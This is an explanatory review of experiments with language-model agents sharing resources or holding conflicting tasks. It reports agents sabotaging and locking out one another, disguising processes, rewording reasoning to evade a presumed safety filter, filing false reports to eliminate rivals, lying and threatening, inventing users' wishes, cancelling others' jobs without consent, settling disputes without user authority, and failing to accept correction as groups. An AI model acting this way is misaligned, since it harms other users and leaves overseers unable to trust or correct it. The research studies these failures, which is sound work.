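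The driving simulations come closer, since a car that yields loses time. But a collision hurts both cars, by an amount the designers set in advance, so the results are useful evidence about harms that both sides want to avoid. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that can profit by delaying someone else without any consequence to itself, and the treatment of waiting pedestrians in Tartu is not encouraging.

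### When copies must act differently

Each naming-game population ran on a single model, which probably made agreement easier. Agents with the same model and similar instructions often make the same choice before they have any experience of each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples from the company's own experiments. In one, 30 agents on the same model started building a game together in a shared code repository. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for a branch, a separate line of work that needs its own name.

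Separate branches need different names, but two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time on the first attempt, even though they could have chosen almost any name. That would have been an impressive start if the task had been to choose matching names. The association that makes a name a good focal point also makes it likely that everyone will try to take it.

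The two assistants on the booking service face this problem when they must split odd and even seconds to avoid blocking each other. Two copies that respond identically to identical information will always choose the same second. If each tosses a coin after every collision, they will separate after two attempts on average. But suppose they change their choice 97.3% of the time after a failure, as the Llama-3.1 agents did. Usually both will change together and collide again. Exactly one of them changes only about 5% of the time, so separating them takes 19 further attempts on average. LLM agents might behave differently if instructed to avoid matching, but the example shows that a rule that works well when agents need to match can work badly when they need to differ.

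An observable difference, such as the order of arrival, could separate them immediately. Similarity helps again here, because copies are likely to interpret the difference in the same way.

Matching choices can do more damage when many agents want a scarce resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is similar to the booking service under extreme load, where heavy polling benefits nobody.

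Similarity among the agents may not be the main cause of the flooded queue, which Anthropic presents as a failure of conformity. Each agent had a reason to poll faster as long as the others held back, so agents built on different models might have flooded the system too. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the same queue with several models and comparing how quickly polling rises. Similarity might mainly affect the timing, because if all agents try the same remedy at once, load jumps before any of them has seen the consequences.

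Copies also had trouble in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In principle, their similarity could have helped, because two agents that are certain to make the same choice can only both cooperate or both defect, and both get a higher reward if they cooperate. But if each copy treats the other's choice as fixed, both will defect, as in the one-off game.

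Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It suggests that a central forum where agents can agree on protocols might help, depending on their instructions and how readily the model cooperates. Being able to communicate is not always enough. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own code, or a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light. Those working on similar projects then ran into similar failures.

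## Experiments with language-model agents that share a resource

In the naming game, an agent lost nothing by going along with the others. A shared fishery is a harder test because each agent can catch more by ignoring what the group needs. Many of the experiments with LLM agents build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

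### The GovSim fishery

Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide privately how much to catch, and the simulation carries out all five decisions at once. The agents then learn what each one caught and discuss it freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. A run counts as a survival if the fishery lasts twelve months.

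The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10. The lake then has 80 tons the next month, and everyone must cut back to 6 tons that month to refill it. Over the two months, the agent that overfished gains 6 tons and each of the others loses 4. If all five take 20 tons, they empty the lake in the first month.

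In 2024, Piatti and colleagues found that communication was essential to success and that no model reached a survival rate of 54%. That survival result is now mainly of historical interest. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the simulated fishery with some of the original models and several newer ones in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived every run. Agents running on GPT-4-turbo caught exactly 120 tons each over the year, the most the lake can sustain, whereas those on GPT-4o were overcautious and caught only 71. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller open models depleted the lake within a month or two.

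The weaker models seem to have failed partly through lack of foresight. When the instructions also stated how much the group could take before the stock would shrink, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models survived all twelve months. But the added sentence both warned the agents of the consequences and gave them all the same number to aim for, which could serve as a focal point.

Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived every time, although the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month. In one conversation, it agreed to keep to 10 tons if everyone else did. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived. With three or four, the fish stock usually collapsed in the first month, before the agents had talked. Discussion can therefore correct a minority that overfishes, provided that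 the stock lasts until the discussion starts.

The wording of the task also mattered a good deal. In a mathematically equivalent version, the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. Most models that had failed in the fishery now succeeded, and some groups discussed taking turns, which none had done when fishing. Agents may therefore be applying human customs about household chores, and a model that shows restraint in one setting may show none in another.

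GovSim's setting favours restraint because the group is closed, everyone sees who took what, and the agents can talk freely. Ostrom's successful commons had these conditions among others, but the booking service lacks them.

### Rules, leaders and kings

Several later versions of the fishery let the agents govern themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed fishing policies and the other agents elected one of the candidates each round. Although the winner could not force anyone to comply, elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6% and the group's total catch-based welfare score by 55.4%.

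In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the rules are binding. Five agents each need 7 units of fish per round, and an agent drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. After each harvest, agents can write a law as a short computer program, for example to cap catches or tax large ones. The simulation tests the law and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, the simulation enforces it in every later round.

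Rehm ran 40 games under each set of conditions, five for each of eight models. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, groups without laws reached the twelfth round without anyone starving in 21 games, and groups with laws did so in 30. This difference would be statistically significant as a single comparison (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). When the sustainable catch shrank to 28 units, enough for only four agents, laws made almost no difference, with one group in 40 avoiding starvation with laws and none without them.

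Laws that would immediately exile a named agent made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then took one law and varied when it would remove an agent and what the ballot showed. Approval was 8% when the preview named the agent to be removed and 55% when the removal would take effect only in a later round. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, and most described the removal in their own words, so they had not overlooked it.

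Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%, mostly by letting the agents support each other until the end. Letting the agents reason longer raised the rate equally, but in that condition every group that survived did so by removing members.

These laws are explicit agreements with a free and infallible enforcer. Agents of rival companies would first need a platform willing to enforce such agreements. They might also vote very differently from Rehm's agents, because each company would write its own agent's instructions. Under fatal scarcity, agents given one added sentence about duty to the community approved their own removal 91% of the time. With a sentence about self-interest, they did so 2.5% of the time. A company whose agent might lose access to a service has an obvious reason to prefer the sentence about self-interest.

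Agents in most of these games know exactly how their actions affect their rewards. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents had to infer the effects of fishing from what happened to themselves and others. They could also give up some of their own reward to punish another agent. Each round, they proposed and voted on a norm in plain language, which was not automatically enforced.

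When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 did best, often lasting close to the limit of 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30. Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models. With neither the vote nor information about how well others were doing, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. Adding only the information raised this to just 18, perhaps because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. Adding only the vote raised it to 27, so an agreed norm helped even without a guarantee that anyone would follow it. Punishment's contribution is less clear because the researchers switched it off only in a separate simulation with simple rule-based agents, where cooperation then declined faster.

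Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents more power than the rest. When all four had equal power, 90% of runs survived all twelve rounds, averaged across six models. A "boss", who chose after seeing what the others had taken, lowered this to 47%. A "king", who could also take everything that was left, lowered it to 23%. If the king could lie about the size of the pool, the figure was 13%.

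The king usually harmed itself as well as the others, although the case resembles one-way harm, in which a priority user crowds out everyone else. Each agent earned a point for every $3 it took and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. The remaining money then doubled, up to a limit of $120. Suppose the three subordinates take $15 each from a full pool. A king who takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points but ends the game, while one who takes $15 earns 20 points and can do so again in the next round. Most of the kings were therefore shortsighted. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 survived, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is much closer to what a calculating exploiter would do.

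### When users copy the assistants that earn more

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when principals can replace agents that do badly. Its motivating example is very similar to the booking service, with many assistants that cannot identify or talk to each other.

They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the requests called for a "Collective" attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one. This produced 9,216 programs for three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

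- In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the threshold game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the group contributes. An agent that doesn't contribute gets 1 more point either way.
- In the common-pool game, each agent takes either a modest share of a stock or twice as much. If everyone is modest, the stock fully regrows. If everyone takes double from a full stock, it never recovers.

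Willis and colleagues first had programs from the same model play each other in groups of up to 256, with varying shares of Selfish programs. Results got worse as the Selfish share rose, but the models differed. Gemini's programs did fairly well in the public goods game even when all were Selfish. But in the common-pool game with 64 players, they achieved only half the possible welfare even when all were Collective.

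In another simulation, each of 512 users started with one model and one attitude. After every four games, each user compared results with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if the other user had earned more. A user with the worst possible result copied one with the best possible result only 73% of the time, and users with equal results copied each other half the time. A few users also switched at random. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest total reward possible in a game to 100% for the highest.

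| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% welfare in the threshold game is not a success either, because a group of 64 would reach about 24% if nobody ever contributed. That score is above zero because the lowest total comes from groups that narrowly miss the threshold and waste their contributions.

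Larger groups do worse partly because each agent gets back less of the benefit it creates. In the public goods game, contributing 1 point returns half a point to the contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, one greedy agent in a group of four lowers the next round's stock by 16% if everyone else is modest. In a group of 64, it lowers the stock by less than 1%, and the other 63 agents bear nearly all of that loss.

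Chance also helps cooperators in small groups. If half the users choose Collective assistants, about one in sixteen four-member groups consists entirely of them. Those groups can earn a great deal, and other users then copy their members. A random group of 64 almost never consists only of Collective assistants, so nearly every group contains free-riders who earn more than the cooperators in it. In the threshold game, Collective assistants are vulnerable even in small groups because they tend to contribute when enough others already do. A user who switches to a Selfish assistant therefore often avoids contributing and still gets the benefit.

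Anonymity makes it harder to respond to free-riding. Each program is told only how many players cooperated in the previous round, so it cannot punish a particular free-rider except by ceasing to cooperate with everyone. In a group of four, that may be a credible threat, since one defection is a third of the other players' moves. In a group of 64, a program that reacts to one defection will destroy cooperation because of a single player, while a program that tolerates a few defections lets each free-rider assume that its own will be tolerated. Anonymity also rules out reputations. But Willis and colleagues did not run a version with identities, so their figures don't show how much of the decline anonymity causes.

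The agents also could not communicate, and the copying simulation was run only with groups of 4 and 64. The results depended on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. The experiment is still closer to the situation of rival principals than GovSim is, because the users choose the agents' attitudes and keep what works for themselves. In those conditions, restraint built into a model by its developer can disappear without any change to the model, as users switch to a different one or ask for a more selfish strategy.

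### Paying to punish

Sanctions might stop this decline if agents can identify free-riders and are willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents that option in a repeated public goods game. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Some models became more cooperative over time, some became less cooperative, some kept their contributions fixed, and the rest fluctuated.

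The most cooperative models were ones not trained to reason at length before answering. Piedrahita and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 90% of the time or more, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models averaged about 40%. One reasoning trace included the conclusion that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain is to free-ride". In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, as the theory of costly punishment predicts for self-interested players.

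Too much punishment can leave agents worse off. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and earned somewhat more when they could punish than when they couldn't. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources. The paper also describes an attempt by Horiguchi and colleagues to reproduce Axelrod's metanorms, which call for punishing those who fail to punish. LLM agents developed these metanorms in some runs. But when their instructions made them very bold and vengeful, two runs in ten ended with nearly everyone cheating and punishing those who punished cheats. This resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among people.

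DeepSeek-R1's results in Gupta and colleagues' fishery and Rehm's runs with extended reasoning show that reasoning does not always make agents less cooperative. Its effect may depend on the incentives. In a fishery, an agent that thinks ahead can see that its own future catches depend on the stock, while in a public goods game it can see that contributing leaves it worse off. If so, better reasoning would help agents prevent harms that both sides want to avoid, but make harms that benefit the agent causing them more common. Borah's results only partly fit this account, because o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the only one of the six models to exhaust the pool in some of the equal games.

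### Reports that remove a competitor

A platform can punish offenders itself and ask agents only to report them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three settings where agents compete. Marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users, chatbots competed for users' preferences, and up to 20 agents fished a shared lake in a setting adapted from GovSim. The agents received rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Under the simplest system, any agent could report any other, and a single report removed the accused agent and set its later rewards to zero.

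Half of the agents were well-behaved and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by further training (fine-tuning) a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the three settings. They made others by prompting the model to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint or an explicit instruction to abuse the reports.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. They also filed many false reports against competitors on the social media platform and in the chatbot market, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. Because of the false reports, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

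In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain that removing any rival marketer or chatbot frees up votes, whether or not that rival follows the rules. In the fishery, restrained competitors leave fish for others, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the greedy ones instead. The fishery also showed every agent's previous catch, which may have made overfishing easier to recognise. But agents that Ye and Steinhardt had merely told to win aggressively filed false reports there at very high rates, and the reports eliminated most of the agents within three rounds.

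Using a small language model to check reports before acting on them helped in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. However, checking every report takes a lot of work, and an agent whose report fails the check can file another. Removing agents that file false reports deters this abuse but also removes honest agents that make a mistake.

The most dependable system kept a score of each agent's reliability as a reporter. For an agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones, the score is

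reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how much more a false report counts than a confirmed one. Everyone starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3, a second to 1/6 and a third to about 0.10. The system adds up the scores of everyone who has reported the same agent and checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but two agents with one false report each would have to accuse the same target. The penalties escalate because an agent could otherwise mix true and false reports and keep a stable score.

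Ye and Steinhardt measured the shares of bad and good agents that each system removed. For the same share of bad agents removed, their best system removed half as many good agents as the simplest one. The reliability score with escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked even better against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned bad agents in the chatbot market.

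This repair depends heavily on the platform, which writes the rules, runs the checks and removes offenders. The agents contribute only information. The population was also fixed, so no agent could escape a bad score by opening a new account. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the model that checks the reports.

### Do these agents have anything at stake?

All these experiments face the objection that a language model has nothing to gain or lose from the shared resource. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that cooperation and defection exist only among parties with interests, whereas a language model learns to predict text and is unaffected by the events it describes. It may therefore play a cooperative character as long as the story calls for one. On this view, a population of such models can show how a convention spreads but not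 whether rivals would form a norm against their interests.

One experiment used 540 agents on three models, in groups of four that drew on a shared store for eight periods. In one version, the rewards were hypothetical. In another, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. An agent had to draw an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive all eight periods. Depending on the model, between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves went bankrupt. When asked how much they would take if others took various amounts, none of the agents answered as a free-rider would, whereas about 30% of people do in a similar test based on a public goods game.

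The agents seem to have followed the story about conserving a shared store and neglected their own survival. But Downes and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the simulation. It always granted requests in full, so one agent's use could never hurt another, and the lack of free-riders therefore proves little. Adding the reserve also changed several things at once, including the arithmetic the agents had to do and their risk of removal. Downes and colleagues propose a further test with real scarcity and agents with varied backgrounds, including a version that reports the same balances but removes no one.

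Models may also recognise the games. Anagnou and Salge point out that Piedrahita and colleagues told their agents they were in a public goods game, which probably appears many times in a model's training data. Changing the names is not enough, because a model may recognise the structure. Hiding the payoffs, as Gupta and colleagues did, makes it harder for a model to reproduce a known solution, but the fishery is still recognisable.

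Anagnou and Salge define an agent as having a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. A prompt can give an agent a stake, and training can leave it with unintended ones, such as a tendency to seek approval. They suggest three checks for whether a pattern of behaviour is a norm. First, the agents' behaviour should become more alike. Second, the pattern should disappear when the agents can no longer reward or punish each other, unless they have since internalised it. Third, repeated runs should be able to settle on different patterns. Experimenters should also measure what agents do after a sanction, since an LLM agent may apologise and then carry on as before.

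For agents of rival principals, it may not matter much whether the model itself has interests. A traveller whose assistant misses a cheap seat bears the loss and can change the assistant's instructions or switch to another model. Willis and colleagues place the stakes with users, who copy whatever earns more. An experiment could go further by paying real people according to how their agents perform and letting them revise the instructions between rounds. If the agents still showed restraint, the objection that models have no interests of their own would be much weaker in this setting, even if the models were only playing a part.

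## Experiments with agents given incompatible tasks or different users

In the fishery games, every agent has the same task and benefits if the stock lasts. Agents that work for different people may have tasks that cannot all succeed, and one agent may be able to finish fastest by undoing another's work.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic tested such a case in August 2026, after observing similar behaviour in real deployments. Each run used three copies of one of the company's Claude models, each working from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. One agent had instructions to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents had four hours per run, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

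The three agents kept replacing each other's versions of the backend. Agents running on every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs as someone else's. Some automated the sabotage to run in a loop.

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled.

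How the runs ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 settled about 60% of their runs by force, according to Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. Dozens of their other runs were still unresolved after four hours, whereas most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

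The conflict resembles the contest over the server, because an endless fight leaves all three users without a usable backend. But an agent with administrator rights can win by locking the others out, which gives each agent a reason to act first, and a more capable agent can do so sooner. Anthropic found that the two Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict more constructively. In some of these runs, the winner reversed the lockout and all three then agreed on a truce, so the 98% includes runs that one agent had already won by force.

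Fear of retaliation does not easily explain those reversals, since an agent without access can do little to retaliate. They probably reflect how Anthropic trained the model. While considering a lockout, one Mythos Preview agent noted in its reasoning that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It apparently assumed that the other agents worked for people in the same organisation. An agent that believed they worked for a competitor might have been less careful, but the experiment did not test this.

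### What kind of restraint the truces were

Truces often began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. It would then apologise in a text file or a commit message, the note that accompanies a code change. The agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. After one fight, an Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

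These truces are explicit agreements, not conventions in Lewis's sense, because the agents had no shared history from which to form expectations about each other. Mythos 5 agents reached truces in almost every run, but agents in one run could not learn from those in another, so the regularity must come from the model and the set-up. An experimenter could test whether it is a norm by putting one Mythos 5 agent among agents that never stop fighting. If the agent resumed fighting, its restraint would depend on theirs, but if it stood down anyway, its restraint would be closer to the habit of consideration described earlier.

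Copies of one model may also reach a truce more easily than different models would, possibly because copies can expect each other to choose alike. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports tests designed to compare theories of rational choice, in which Mythos 5 was less likely than many earlier models to choose as causal decision theory recommends. Under that theory, copies treat each other's choices as fixed and so defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic does not link this result to the truces, and an agent could rely much less on its opponent's similarity if the opponent ran on another model.

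The models behaved differently when they had a common goal and could divide the work. In Anthropic's experiment with agents building a game together, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided these conflicts by keeping to files they had written themselves. This resembles the rule that whoever holds a thing keeps it, but it also meant that the agents collaborated very little. A shared backend is harder to divide this way when each of three agents has to convert all of it.

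### Did the losing agents serve their users?

If only one migration can be kept, at least two users will not get what they asked for. An agent that stops and asks a human to decide delays its user's work but leaves the decision with people. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by proposing a contest that compared how well the application performed in each language. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and left the codebase to the Rust agent.

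The Rust agent had expected to win. In its reasoning, it called the contest "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it was picking measurements that suited it. Performance is a sensible basis for choosing a backend, but so are maintenance costs and how well the staff know the language, and those might have favoured a different agent.

Accepting the contest over the server was better for the losers than fighting on, but drawing lots would have been better still. Suppose a migration to the requested language is worth 10 to a user, a migration to another language 0, and an endless fight −10. If the three agents draw lots, each user can expect 10/3, or about 3.33. If they hold a contest that the Rust agent wins nine times in ten and the others split the remaining chance equally, the Rust user can expect 9 and the other two 0.5 each.

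The losing agents were arguably right to stop fighting. Their users presumably wanted a working application, which continued fighting would have prevented. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy shoes, which carries unstated limits on size and price. Similarly, a request to migrate a backend does not authorise an agent to wreck the machine it runs on. If the three users were colleagues, their employer might have preferred the fastest version to three half-finished ones.

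The objection to the settlement is that the agents had no authority to make it. A user might have wanted Go for a reason not in the instructions, such as compatibility with another system, and an agent that concedes without asking cannot take that reason into account. Anthropic treats the episode as an example of autonomy gained at the expense of human oversight. The agents could have held the contest, reported the result and left all three versions in place until the users responded.

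An agent's readiness to go along with its peers can also cause harm outside the group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) discusses OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents contributed to this. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks it is important to find out how readily agents will abandon their own task for a group's. Anderson also cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when each agent in it accepts correction individually.

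Training an agent to resist pressure from others can have harmful side effects. According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it began lying to and threatening its rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to this training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Developers therefore have to make an agent firm enough to protect its user, but not so stubborn that it treats every obstacle as an attack.

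Agents also misjudge whose wishes count when they deal with people instead of other agents. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes agents that obeyed people who were not their owners. One agent responded to a dispute about confidential information by disabling its whole email client, without properly checking that the information was gone.

Users who discover that their agents give in may switch to more stubborn ones, much as users did in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. A user whose agent lost the contest could tell the next one never to concede. If all three users did this, their agents would resume their endless fight. Agents that report a proposed settlement before accepting it would give users less reason to demand stubbornness, although a user could still reject every settlement.

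### A conflict that nobody planned

Agents can also interfere with each other when all their tasks could succeed. Anthropic found one such case while monitoring internal use and tests of Mythos 5. The agents were solving mathematics problems, and the software sometimes started several of them in the same directory by accident. These agents shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many stopped the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. Some started decoy processes, gave their programs misleading names, or wrote scripts that removed duplicates automatically.

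Some of the agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for certain words and stopping their processes, so they changed their vocabulary. An agent with this belief would not think of negotiating, because it does not know there is anyone to negotiate with. In the migration experiment, too, the agents first mistook conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction. A notice in the shared directory that listed who was working there might have prevented much of the damage in both cases, and this would be easy to test.

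Anthropic describes such conflicts as very rare, and its monitoring found only this one. But a shared directory brought many independent agents into conflict in this incident, so the number of incidents is weak evidence of how likely agents are to conflict when they share a directory. Perhaps few of the agents Anthropic monitored shared one.

The incident also helps in judging the 98% truce rate, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more likely than many recent models to consider that it might be in a test. When the company suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, its behaviour did not change dramatically. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check was not specific to conflicts between agents. In the accidental case, the same model fought in a setting that nobody had designed to study conflict, and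 Anthropic reports no truce.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Most people who share a resource do not have directly opposed goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied milder rivalry, in which the users' requests compete but leave room for compromise. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Their jobs need more than the budget allows.
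- Four programmers want their corrections merged into shared software before a deadline, but there is time to test only some of them.
- Urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full. To see one of them in time, an agent must move a routine appointment and find that patient another slot.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish.

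Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served every user, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages, and the table gives results for those teams and for coordinators. For the token budget and the software deadline, the figures are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

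| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the specific request about twice as often as separate agents that could communicate. Separate agents that could not communicate rarely honoured it. In the token-budget environment, teams that could not communicate achieved 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

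In the clinic, agents that could not message each other did at least as well as those that could with four of the five models. With Opus 5 they did clearly better, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 70% in the matched runs with messaging. The agents without messaging still shared a calendar and patient notes, so they could see what others had done without asking. A good shared record may be more useful to rivals than a chat channel, especially if they would not trust each other's messages.

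In the group orders, agents often acted before they had read their messages. The agent that placed the order had received the special request in 94–99% of completed team runs, but the message had entered its context before it ordered in only 47–67%. Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. According to a Claude model that judged the transcripts, this happened in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. An agreement between agents is less useful if either agent may have invented what its user wants.

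### Too much restraint, and too little

Some teams did badly because many of their agents took no action. With the shared token budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four (about 2.6 agents per team), but only 10% did in teams of sixteen (about 1.6 per team). The small and large teams were given different scenarios, but the pattern suggests that agents waited for someone else to take charge.

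In the clinic, agents were too reluctant to disturb existing bookings. When Opus 5 agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had usually booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They did this for 75% of the missed patients who gave all the details in one call and 57% of those who gave them over several calls. "First come" had the same weakness in the contest over the server.

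Other agents showed too little restraint. The tool for managing the token budget let any agent cancel any researcher's jobs. On average, GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped other researchers' jobs without agreement or notice 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Opus 5 also spread completed work more evenly among the researchers than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models.

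A Claude model judged whether each affected agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain. But only a very large judging error could explain the gap between Opus 5 and the GPT and Qwen models.

Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it. This could happen if, for example, four researchers share a budget of 100, and each has a job that needs 50 and is worthless unless finished. If each job gets 25, none finishes. If one agent cancels two of the jobs, the other two finish. The researchers whose jobs it cancelled would also have had nothing under the even split, but they lost their chance of being among the two who succeeded. In the actual experiment, spending on unfinished work was the factor most strongly associated with the lower scores of larger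 teams.

The higher scores do not prove that interference helped. In many runs few agents did anything, and a run with more active agents is likely to have both more finished jobs and more cancelled ones. Even if interference did help the group, a rival principal would care about its own result. A company whose job is cancelled gains nothing from a competitor's success unless the competitor compensates it. Asking for consent would at least let the two agents try to agree on a price.

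### Repairs that came from outside

Paliskara and colleagues found an effective repair for each environment, but the experimenters supplied all of them.

For the token budget, they added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the total value of the finished work. In some versions, only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only advise. Claude teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size, even when the leader had no power, like the elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

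Programmers' agents did not need a leader if they knew which corrections mattered most. On their own, they merged only 19–49% of pairs of corrections in order of importance, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. When the experimenters gave every agent the release manager's priorities and a leader immediately dropped the least important correction, the teams reached 97% of the best value on both Claude models. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last correction. The published order works like the signal in the contest over the server, but an agent at the bottom of the list accepts it only if its user does not object to losing.

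The fix for the clinic was a set of standing instructions that required agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on relevant information from any caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. Both results were better than either model's coordinator had achieved without the instructions.

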